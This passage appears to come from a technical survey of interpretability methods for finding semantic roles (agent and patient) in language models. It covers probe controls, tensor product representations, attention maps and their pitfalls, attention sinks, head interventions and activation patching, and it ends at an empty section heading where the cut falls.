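The control needs adapting for roles. In a balanced set of reversible sentences, "teacher" is the agent half the time, so memorising single words doesn't help a probe. But the sentence structure and the first noun together determine the agent, so a probe could memorise an answer for each combination, such as "passive, teacher first", without learning anything general. A better control gives each combination a random label, keeps that label for every verb, and tests the probe on new verbs.

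*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts controls in a similar way. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On the second control, all 50 main probes had a higher area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for roles is to shuffle the labels among sentences with the same structure.

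*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best solution is then to only memorise each word's label, so the control may be easy for reasons unrelated to the real task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that used a learned prompt scored 74.48% on a control task with a random label for each word, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the control accuracy partly to the model's vectors, which contain word identity and so make the random labels easy to derive. The vectors in a role study contain the nouns too,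 so low selectivity is a reason for doubt but does not show that roles are absent.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can transmit the labels, counting the bits needed to describe the probe as well as those needed to correct its errors. The paper argues that this method needs less tuning than control tasks.

Testing on new words also controls for memorisation, which is the purpose of a control task. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do no better than chance on a control task for words it did not see in training. With entirely new nouns, selectivity is therefore just accuracy minus chance.

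### Untrained models and trainable embeddings

A transformer with random weights still mixes information between words, and a classifier trained on its output can learn a good deal from it. The difference in the classifier's accuracy between a trained and an untrained model of the same shape is a better estimate of what language training contributed than its accuracy on the trained model alone.

Griffiths and Musolesi use this comparison in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four small transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text and tested them on QA-SRL, a dataset that expresses roles as questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the question "Who took a walk?" has the answer "the dog". The model reads the question, a separator and the sentence. Two linear classifiers then score every token as the possible start or end of the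 answer:

start scores = *H w*ₛₜₐᵣₜ

end scores = *H w*ₑₙ𝒹

where *H* contains the final vectors of all the tokens. The measure is F1, which here reflects the overlap between the predicted and the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Condition | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer, trainable word embeddings | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen pre-trained transformer, trainable word embeddings | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
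| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Untrained transformer, only the separator trainable | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Frozen pre-trained transformer, only the separator trainable | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

The column headings give the number of transformer parameters in millions, excluding the embeddings (the table that turns each token into its initial vector). "Frozen" means that training on the questions does not change the transformer's weights.

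The frozen models beat the untrained ones by 12 to 19 points, but in both conditions the word embeddings were also learning from the role questions. The embeddings make up roughly nine-tenths of all parameters in the smallest model and nearly 30% in the largest, which gives the classifier too much freedom to count as a linear probe of a fixed model. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that ordinary language training teaches roles.

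Griffiths and Musolesi did this because the separator had no such function during pre-training, and a completely fixed model might fail because it could not interpret the input format. They also point out that embeddings contain no information about order, so "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" use the same ones. Any sensitivity to who bit whom must therefore come from the frozen layers. But new embeddings change what those layers receive, and may make them do things they did not do after pre-training. The untrained baseline also gets new embeddings, but a pre-trained transformer may simply be easier to adapt.

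Two further tests limit this freedom. In one, the researchers trained probes on single layers of the pre-trained models, with the embeddings unchanged, and obtained F1 scores of 10 to 26. These probes had only 500 training examples, so comparing their scores with the untrained baseline of 24 to 26 cannot show that pre-training contributed nothing.

The other test, in the last two rows of the table, is more informative. When only the separator was trainable, the advantage of pre-training was 2.7 points at 18.9 million parameters and 3.6 points at 56.7 million, both statistically significant. The two smaller models showed no reliable advantage, possibly because training a single token did not let them adapt enough to the task. Most of the original gap of 12 to 19 points therefore depended on adapting the embeddings.

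It is also unclear how much of any QA-SRL score reflects role assignment. The sentences are natural text, and a model can often answer a "When" question by finding a time expression. Such questions test roles in a broad sense, but not whether a model can tell the agent from the patient in a reversible sentence.

The best layer varied so widely between models that no single depth can serve as the role layer for others. The best layer was 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small (F1 31.2) and 17 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters (F1 35.1). In the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, it was 17%, 33% and 42% of the way up, respectively.

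### Sentence vectors that follow grammar

Denning and colleagues' reversible sentences are a harder test, and the results were much weaker. They first compared whole sentence vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They took each sentence vector from a special token that summarises the input in BERT, and from the final full stop in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion). They also rescaled each number in the vectors by its usual range, so that a few large values could not dominate the comparison.

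In the simple active and passive sentences, grammar affected similarity more than roles did across the layers of all four models, the reverse of the human ratings. In the giving sentences, which had 12 structures, similarity fell in every model as two sentences differed in more grammatical features (active or passive, type of dative, cleft or simple), whether or not they shared roles.

People rated sentence pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles at every level of grammatical difference. GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon showed this pattern only when the sentences differed in one feature, and BERT did not show it at any level. With two or three differences, roles had no detectable effect in BERT, Llama 2 or Persimmon, and in GPT-2 the pairs with reversed roles were more similar.

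Similarity uses all the numbers in a vector, so it can miss information confined to a few of them. Denning and colleagues therefore trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. It used the difference between two sentence vectors to predict whether the sentences assigned the same roles. They ran 66 rounds, each with two structures held out, 9,000 pairs for training and 200 for testing.

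Many layers scored significantly above the chance level of 50%, but most stayed below 60%. Layer 5 of GPT-2 did best, averaging about 63%. Its accuracy in individual rounds ranged from 32% to 99.5%, and nearly 35% of the rounds were at chance or lower. Accuracy was 66% for sentences that differed in one grammatical feature and 54% for those that differed in three.

The 63% figure may be too high, because it is the highest value among the 92 layers of the four models. Even so, it is well below the 83% of structure pairings on which the simple "by" rule succeeds. The classifier learned neither a general representation of roles nor a good imitation of that rule. A random split would have hidden this, because every test structure would also have appeared in training.

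### Near-perfect probes on one structure

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) obtained almost the opposite result from the same kind of token. Their sentences all follow the pattern "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs, giving 29,645 combinations. They trained linear probes to predict the subject, verb and object from the final layer at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

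Accuracy was high for all three language models. In three models designed to produce sentence vectors, for which the paper lists exact figures, it ranged from 96.5% to 100%. Random guessing would identify a noun correctly about 1.3% of the time. A single vector can therefore encode both participants and the role of each.

The probes do not show that the record concerns agents and patients, because the subject in these sentences is always the agent and always comes first. The random split also gives every test sentence a structure the probe was trained on. Zhang and McCoy fixed the structure to study how a vector stores its contents. Their account of this storage suggests another reason why the two studies disagree.

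### Tensor products, and probes as unbinding

A tensor product representation stores fillers and roles in one vector while keeping track of which belongs to which. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role a vector *r*. Their tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is a table containing every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. The table for a whole sentence is the sum of its bindings:

*S* = *f*_lawyer ⊗ *r*_agent + *f*_author ⊗ *r*_patient + *f*_save ⊗ *r*_verb

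To recover the agent, multiply *S* by an unbinding vector *u*_agent, chosen so that its product with *r*_agent is 1 and its product with every other role vector is 0. All the other terms vanish:

*S u*_agent = *f*_lawyer

Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

As a small example without the verb, let *f*_lawyer = (2, 1), *f*_author = (0, 3), *r*_agent = (1, 0) and *r*_patient = (0, 1). The sentence table then has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The agent's vector is in the first column and the patient's is in the second, so unbinding the agent means reading off the first column, (2, 1), which is the lawyer's vector.

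Zhang and McCoy propose that a model's activation is approximately a flattened and linearly transformed version of such a table:

*h* = *W* vec(*S*) + *b*

where vec writes the table as one long list. A linear probe can then undo *W* approximately, unbind a role, and compare the result with the vector of each known noun. Each step is linear, so together they amount to one matrix of probe weights.

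They tested this by fitting filler vectors, role vectors and *W* to the activations, then calculating the probe weights from the fit instead of training a probe. In the three sentence-vector models, the calculated probes were 89.6% to 100% accurate. These probes used the same noun vectors for subjects and objects, which is evidence that the models represent a noun in related ways in both positions. The fit to the language models was good but incomplete, accounting for 64% to 74% of the variation in their activations, compared with 90% or more for the sentence-vector models.

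### What a role swap does to the vector

If Zhang and McCoy are right, it is possible to work out what happens to a sentence vector when two participants swap roles. Let *S*₁ be the table for "the lawyer saved the author" and *S*₂ the table for "the author saved the lawyer". The verb's term is the same in both and cancels:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *f*_lawyer ⊗ *r*_agent + *f*_author ⊗ *r*_patient − *f*_author ⊗ *r*_agent − *f*_lawyer ⊗ *r*_patient

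= *f*_lawyer ⊗ (*r*_agent − *r*_patient) − *f*_author ⊗ (*r*_agent − *r*_patient)

= (*f*_lawyer − *f*_author) ⊗ (*r*_agent − *r*_patient)

The change depends on the nouns as well as the roles. In the numerical example, it is (2, −2) ⊗ (1, −1), a table with the rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). If *f*_teacher = (3, 2) and *f*_pilot = (1, 0), swapping the teacher and the pilot gives (2, 2) ⊗ (1, −1), with the rows (2, −2) and (2, −2). The two changes are perpendicular, so a classifier that has learned to detect the first cannot detect the second.

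More generally, the overlap between two such changes equals the overlap between the two noun differences, multiplied by the squared length of *r*_agent − *r*_patient. If the noun differences are unrelated, so are the directions of change, and a probe has no single "roles reversed" direction to find at the end of a sentence.

A probe that predicts which noun is the agent avoids this difficulty because it has a separate row of weights for every noun. It compares one pair of rows to choose between the lawyer and the author, and a different pair to choose between the teacher and the pilot. The unbinding vector is the same each time. However, the probe can predict only nouns from its training data, so a fair test uses those nouns in pairs that didn't appear in training.

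This may help explain why Dawlah and colleagues' probes failed on new noun pairs when applied at the end of the sentence. It does not explain why accuracy fell below chance, since a perpendicular direction would put it at chance. A single agent direction is more likely to exist at the noun itself, because the vector there mainly concerns one participant, and a role could change every noun's vector in much the same way.

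### Why "same roles or not" is hard for a linear classifier

Denning and colleagues' label has another problem, which depends on the order in which they subtracted the vectors. Suppose the active sentence always comes first and the passive second. Let *g* be the part of the difference due to grammar, and *d* the change produced by swapping the lawyer and the author.

| Agent in the active sentence | Agent in the passive sentence | Same roles? | Active minus passive |
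|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Lawyer | Yes | *g* |
| Author | Author | Yes | *g* |
| Lawyer | Author | No | *g* + *d* |
| Author | Lawyer | No | *g* − *d* |

A linear classifier turns each difference into a score and applies one cut-off. The pairs with the same roles all get the same score, while one reversed pair scores higher and the other scores lower by the same amount. So no cut-off can separate the two classes, and the best one classifies three of the four pairs correctly. This is the XOR problem, the standard example of a rule that a linear classifier cannot learn. The answer depends on whether two inputs match, and neither input is informative alone.

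The limit applies to any vectors a model produces, not just tensor products. The two "yes" differences add up to the same total as the two "no" differences, so their scores do too. The two "yes" scores therefore cannot both lie on one side of the cut-off with both "no" scores on the other. Joining the two vectors end to end instead of subtracting them gives the same 75% limit. Putting each pair in random order also gives this limit on average.

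The problem disappears if the roles determine which sentence comes first. If the sentence with the lawyer as agent always comes first in a reversed pair, every reversed pair contains +*d* rather than −*d*, and a suitable cut-off may exist.

Denning and colleagues do not state the order they used. Their count of 9,000 training pairs implies that each pair appeared only once, which fits either arrangement. But one round reached 99.5%, far above the 75% limit. If they used plain differences, as they describe, the pairs in that round cannot all have followed a fixed order of structures or a random one. XOR is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the low average.

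The grammatical part, *g*, is a more likely cause than the dependence on nouns. If *g* is large compared with *d*, a cut-off that works for ten structures can be badly wrong for two others. This would account for the wide spread between rounds, and it fits the strong effect of grammar on similarity. The dependence on nouns is not a full explanation either, because the same 50 sets of words appeared in training and testing, and the classifier could have learned a suitable response to each set.

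The most direct way to compare the two studies is to train a probe to name the agent, as Zhang and McCoy's probes name the subject, and test it on varied structures like Denning and colleagues'. If its training included only active sentences, three short sentences would show what it had learned:

| Test sentence | Answer of a first-noun probe | Answer of a subject probe | Answer of an agent probe |
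|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher pushed the pilot. | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher |
| The pilot was pushed by the teacher. | Pilot | Pilot | Teacher |
| It was the pilot who the teacher pushed. | Pilot | Teacher | Teacher |

Some probes may identify neither person as the agent, because an unfamiliar sentence structure has shifted the whole vector. In that case the probe needs several structures in its training data and others kept for testing. If it then identifies the agent reliably, there is no need for a separate classifier for "same roles or not". Comparing the probe's outputs for the two sentences is enough. This comparison is simple, but a linear classifier cannot make it internally.

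## Reading attention maps and other pictures of a model's internals

Denning and colleagues could barely tell from sentence vectors whether two sentences assigned the same roles, but they did much better with the attention weights of certain heads in BERT. These weights set how much each token contributes when a head updates another token. Researchers often display them as maps, in which a link from a verb to its agent is so easy to spot that readers can easily read too much into it.

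### The formula and a worked map

An attention head turns each token's vector into three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

α*ᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₗ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₗ* / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by the sum makes the weights from each token add up to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights:

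*oᵢ* = Σⱼ α*ᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

An attention map is the table of all the attention weights α*ᵢⱼ* for one head and one sentence. The table below shows part of a map, with invented weights, for "The pilot was pushed by the teacher" in a model where every token can attend to the whole sentence, as in BERT. The separator is a special token that BERT's input format places at the end of a text.

| From | To "pilot" | To "pushed" | To "teacher" | To the separator | To all other tokens |
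|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pilot" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "pushed" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "teacher" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The verb's attention weight on the agent, "teacher", is 5.5 times its weight on "pilot". Because the weights depend exponentially on the match scores, a difference of only about 1.7 between the two scores produces this ratio.

The map is compatible with a head that attends to the agent. It is equally compatible with a head that attends to the last noun, the noun after "by" or the first noun to the right of the verb, because "teacher" is all of these.

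### From a map to a test

A test needs a number for each head. For agents, one option is

role score = average of (α from verb to agent − α from verb to patient)

taken over many sentences. The invented map contributes 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. Suppose that in "The teacher pushed the pilot" the verb again gives 0.55 to the noun on its right, which is now the pilot, and 0.10 to the teacher. That sentence contributes −0.45, the average is zero, and the head turns out to follow position. The score of a real agent head would stay positive in both sentences, and in clefts as well.

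A full test goes as follows:

1. Fix the score, including which token attends to which, before looking at any results.
2. Combine the pieces of split words. A common method is to add up the weights going to the pieces and average the weights coming from them, so that each word's weights still sum to 1.
3. Compute the score for every head on sentences with several structures and both role assignments.
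4. Compare each head with simple rules based on position, such as "the noun two words to the left".
5. Correct for the number of heads.
6. Pick the best head on half of the sentences and report its score on the other half.

Correcting for the number of heads tested matters because some heads will match any pattern by chance. If none of BERT's 144 heads followed roles, about seven would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) has 1,024 heads, so about 51 would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for 144 heads gives a threshold of about 0.00035. A researcher who also tries ten different links per head has run 1,440 tests and has to divide by that number.

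*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) is a good example of scoring each attention head, though for word meanings rather than semantic roles. In Pythia-14M (14 million parameters), one head gave an average weight of 0.76 to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "marinated" or "friendly" before "lamb". This was 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. The head's attention also changed during training at about the same time as the model's performance on these words, which is further, though correlational, evidence that the two are connected.

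A looser criterion can pick out heads for almost anything. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) lists heads in Qwen3-4B as selective for semantic roles. It counts five as selective for objects because they gave objects more attention on average than "noise" words. This average cannot distinguish patients from grammatical objects unless the sentences include passives.

### Early searches in BERT

Most of the early work looked for grammar. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated every head of BERT-base as a ready-made classifier whose prediction for each word was the word to which it gave most attention. They scored these predictions on newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations, and compared them with the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Four of the relations they tested matter for roles:

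| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb ("was" to "pushed") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition to its object ("by" to "teacher") | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |

Head 8-10 identifies direct objects far better than the positional rule does, but this is not evidence that it finds patients in general. The patient of a passive sentence is not a direct object, so the score does not measure what the head does in passives. A model that combined the heads for passive auxiliaries and prepositions would have most of what is needed to find the agent of a passive, but accuracy on separate relations cannot show whether BERT combines them.

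No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best one was right for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Another study, described in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), found less structure. Attention weights were close to uniform and only weakly indicated which subject belonged to which verb.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied relations closer to semantic roles. They used FrameNet, a database that labels the participants in types of situation, such as the buyer and seller in a commercial transaction. They selected 473 short sentences from it in which the words linked by the annotation were at least two tokens apart, to exclude heads that only attend to a neighbouring word. For each head, they averaged the largest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence.

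Two of the 144 heads, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209, were above the 99th percentile. But 1% of 144 is 1.44, so one or two heads will be above the 99th percentile whatever the data. The example Kovaleva and colleagues give is also an easy one. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads link "agitated" to "he", the subject and only participant in the sentence. They themselves call the result "limited evidence", which seems right.

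### A head in BERT that follows agents

Denning and colleagues ran a much stricter test on their sentences about giving, which used 12 structures. They took the attention weights between the words for the two people, the verb and the thing given. Of the 12 directed links between these four words, they left out the two between the verb and the thing given, which involve neither person. This gave 10 weights per sentence.

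For each head, a linear classifier received the 10 weights from one sentence and the 10 from another, and predicted whether the two sentences assigned the same roles. As with the sentence vectors, the test used structures held out from training. The results were corrected for multiple comparisons across 144 tests.

Several heads did well. The best, head 5 in layer 11, reached an average accuracy of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.784 to 0.801. It also coped with changes in grammar:

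| Grammatical features that differ | Best head in BERT | Best sentence vectors (GPT-2, layer 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.801 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.624 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.542 |

Denning and colleagues compare these figures with 0.703 for people, which is the share of participants who rated same-role pairs as more similar on average. The participants were not asked to classify anything, so the comparison does not show that the head is better than people at working out roles.

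In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and so did the thing given. The patient also attended more to the agent than the agent did to the patient. All three differences were highly significant and held in most of the structures.

These direct comparisons are stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy of 0.79, because the order of the sentences in each pair may have helped the classifier. If that order were random or depended only on the structures, accuracy could not exceed 75%, so the roles must have affected the order of at least some pairs, and this can leak information. Suppose a list has all the sentences with the man as agent first, then all those with the woman as agent, with the structures in the same sequence both times. If the pairs follow the order of the list, same-role pairs always have their structures in that sequence, while half of the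 reversed pairs have them the other way round. A classifier that recognised only structures could then reach 75%, although testing on new structures makes this harder.

The "by" rule is a simpler explanation than role assignment, and it alone would classify 83% of structure pairings correctly. The rule fails only on sentences such as "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to", so a head that attends to the man there is doing more than following the rule.

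Finally, the result is a correlation, and layer 11 is at or near the top of a 12-layer model, so BERT has little processing left that could use this head's output.

### Why the test left out left-to-right models

Denning and colleagues used only BERT because their left-to-right models cannot provide all ten attention weights. In "The woman was given the milk by the man", for example, the verb cannot attend to the agent in these models because the agent comes later in the sentence.

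Filling the missing links with zeros would not help, because a classifier could learn word order from the zeros alone. Each pair of words has one link that points backwards and one that points forwards, so five of the ten weights would always be zero, and the order of the words determines which five.

A better test for such models measures attention from a token after both participants. In the prompt "The pilot was pushed by the teacher. Who pushed someone? The", a researcher can compare how much weight the final "The" gives to "teacher" and to "pilot". The model predicts its answer at this token, so the role should matter there. Comparing each sentence with its reversal, "The teacher was pushed by the pilot", cancels out any preference for a particular position.

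### Attention with nothing to collect

Attention heads often direct most of their attention to tokens that carry little information. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention went to the separator token, which would receive about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They suggest that a head does this when it has no useful information to add. In head 8-10, for instance, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes to the attention on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

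Left-to-right models do something similar with the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other models. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the rule that attention weights must add up to 1. Under this explanation, weight that no other token attracts must still be assigned to some token, and the first one is available to every later token.

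Heads that attend to the first token regardless of its role can be mistaken for agent heads. In "Teachers pushed pilots", the agent may be the first token, so a large share of the model's heads would seem to favour agents. Starting the input with the special token that marks the beginning of a text usually prevents this, but only in models trained that way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained with this marker always in first place stop concentrating attention on the first token when the marker is missing, while models trained without it concentrate attention on whatever token comes first. The safest course is to keep the input format used in training and never score attention to the first token.

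Attention to such tokens can have little effect because a weight is only half of what determines a token's contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head as

*yᵢ* = Σⱼ α*ᵢⱼ* *f*(*xⱼ*)

where *xⱼ* is the vector of token *j* and *f*(*xⱼ*) is what remains of it after the head's value and output transformations. The size of the contribution is therefore α*ᵢⱼ* ‖*f*(*xⱼ*)‖, the weight multiplied by the length of the transformed vector. In the invented map, "teacher" gives 0.65 to the separator and 0.10 to "pushed". If the lengths are 0.2 and 2, the contributions are 0.13 and 0.20, and the verb matters more despite its much smaller weight.

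Something like this happens in BERT-base. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) finds the same pattern in diffusion language models, where the token that attracts spare attention has the shortest value vector.

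In role studies, raw weights therefore exaggerate the importance of separators and punctuation. They also exaggerate the importance of very common words, probably including "was" and "by", because BERT's vectors for frequent words are shorter. Raw weights distort a comparison between "teacher" and "pilot" less if each is the agent equally often, but vector lengths still vary by around 22% within a typical head. Computing both measures takes little extra work.

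A vector's length doesn't fully measure its importance either. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites work arguing that the token collecting spare attention holds information about the whole input. A short vector may also matter a great deal if later components are sensitive to its direction.

### Words, positions and mixed information

An attention map labels each position with a word, but after the first layer the vector at that position also contains information from other words. By layer 11, ten rounds of attention have added to the vector at "teacher". A head that attends to "teacher" may be collecting the teacher's identity, the fact that the clause is passive, or something about the pilot. A head could also collect the agent's identity from the full stop, in which case its map would show no link to the agent.

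Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found evidence that mixing information across words weakens the connection between attention and importance. They compared attention weights with gradients, which estimate each input word's effect on the prediction by how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 in a recurrent network, where the vector at each word depends on the whole text, and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately.

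### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain predictions. They reasoned that if a model rates a review as negative because it attends to "waste", moving the attention elsewhere should change the rating. In one such review, they could shift nearly all the attention to the word "was" without affecting the output, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. They found similar alternative weightings for many other texts. One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

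Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this test is too permissive because Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without checking whether the model could produce them. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

They also pointed out that some of the tasks barely needed attention. With equal weights for every word, the F1 score for classifying news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is no surprise that changing the weights had little effect. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

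In their most telling experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the learned attention weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The original weights had evidently identified useful words. But the model trained to attend differently classified film reviews as accurately as the original, which confirmed part of Jain and Wallace's case under stricter conditions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted that attention weights correlate only weakly with other measures of importance.

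The remaining dispute is largely about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model actually reached its output. An attention map that links verbs to agents is plausible, but locating roles requires a faithful explanation, and both papers advise against relying on attention weights alone for that.

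Both papers studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer just before the output. Their numbers do not apply to transformers, which have many heads in successive layers, but the general worry does. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review later work and conclude that attention maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the heads.

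### High attention without an effect

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested the connection directly in current language models, using translations that depend on context. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model has to find the noun that "it" refers to, because the German pronoun depends on that noun's gender. The study covers 50 combinations of model, language and phenomenon, in EuroLLM (1.7 and 9 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 billion).

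Their method sets the attention from one word to another to a chosen value and lets the remaining weights shrink or grow in proportion. In the invented map, raising the weight from "pushed" to "teacher" from 0.55 to 0.99 would lower the weight to "pilot" from 0.10 to about 0.002. This makes it possible to separate three claims about a head:

- It attends to the relation, as its average weight shows.
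- The model needs this attention, so performance falls when the weight drops to 0.01.
- More of this attention would help, so performance rises when the weight goes up to 0.99.

The three often did not match. Many heads with high average attention to the relevant word brought no improvement when Maka and colleagues raised that attention further, possibly because the heads' effect was already at its maximum. To check this, the team lowered that attention for two such heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, to as little as 0.01. Accuracy did not fall significantly, so the model did not need the attention that made these heads look important. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads perform the same function.

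Raising attention did help for some heads. In the same model, raising the attention of head 18-6 improved accuracy on German pronouns by 3 percentage points, from 83.1%. The pattern also extended beyond translation. When EuroLLM 1.7B had to complete sentences such as "John gave a book to" with the right name, raising a head's attention to a name generally did not improve the result if the head already attended strongly to it.

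None of these tasks involves choosing between an agent and a patient, and a weight of 0.99 is far from what most heads normally produce. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat BERT's head 5 in layer 11 as part of how the model handles roles until someone has changed its attention and measured the result. An absence of any effect would be ambiguous too, since several other heads in BERT also distinguish the roles and could take over. (Switching off whole heads raises the same problem.)

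### Plots of activations

Researchers also plot the activations themselves, after reducing each vector from hundreds of numbers to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and plots each vector along the first two. The other common method, t-SNE, arranges the points so that vectors that are close together in the model stay close on the page. It does not preserve larger distances, so the gap between two clusters means little.

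In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi applied both methods to the final feed-forward layers of their four small transformers and coloured the points by role. Agents formed a partly separate group in every model, while most other roles overlapped. In the model with 3.2 million transformer parameters, the two PCA directions accounted for 14.8% of the variance, so the plot omits most of it. The share fell from 19.2% in the smallest model to 7.3% in the largest.

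Overlap in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model does not distinguish the roles. PCA selects the directions in which the vectors vary most, regardless of what the variation means. In Denning and colleagues' sentences, grammar affected the vectors more than roles did, so a PCA plot of those vectors would probably separate active sentences from passive ones first. A clear difference between agents and patients could lie in a direction that the plot leaves out.

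A visible cluster can also mislead. In Griffiths and Musolesi's data, agents are typically the answers to "who" questions, so the agent points could cluster because of the question word, or because of animacy or an early position in the sentence. A simple check is to colour the same points by question word, position and grammatical subject. If one of those colourings separates the points as cleanly as the roles do, the cluster is no reason to think that the model represents agents.

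## Patching activations between sentences

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, tests the locations that probes and attention maps suggest. It copies an activation from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another. If the copied activation carries the information that determines the answer, the model should now give the first sentence's answer when it processes the second.

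### The procedure and the restoration score

The steps below adapt to roles the general recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

1. Choose two prompts whose tokens line up and that differ in one respect, such as who pushed whom. Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, even when both are normal sentences.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
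3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the residual stream at the full stop after layer 10, with the saved activation from the same place. Everything later in the model recomputes as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
6. Repeat for other places in the model and for many pairs of prompts.

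The clean prompt might be "The teacher pushed the pilot. Who pushed someone? The", and the corrupted one the same text with the two nouns exchanged. The usual measurement is the logit difference:

LD = logit(teacher) − logit(pilot)

A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so this is the same measure as the one Dawlah and colleagues use. The restoration score puts it on a common scale:

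score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and +1 after the patch. The score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted values are close, because the formula then divides by a small number. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, therefore keeps only pairs whose values differ by more than 0.5 and whose clean value is positive.

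### Damage that looks like transfer

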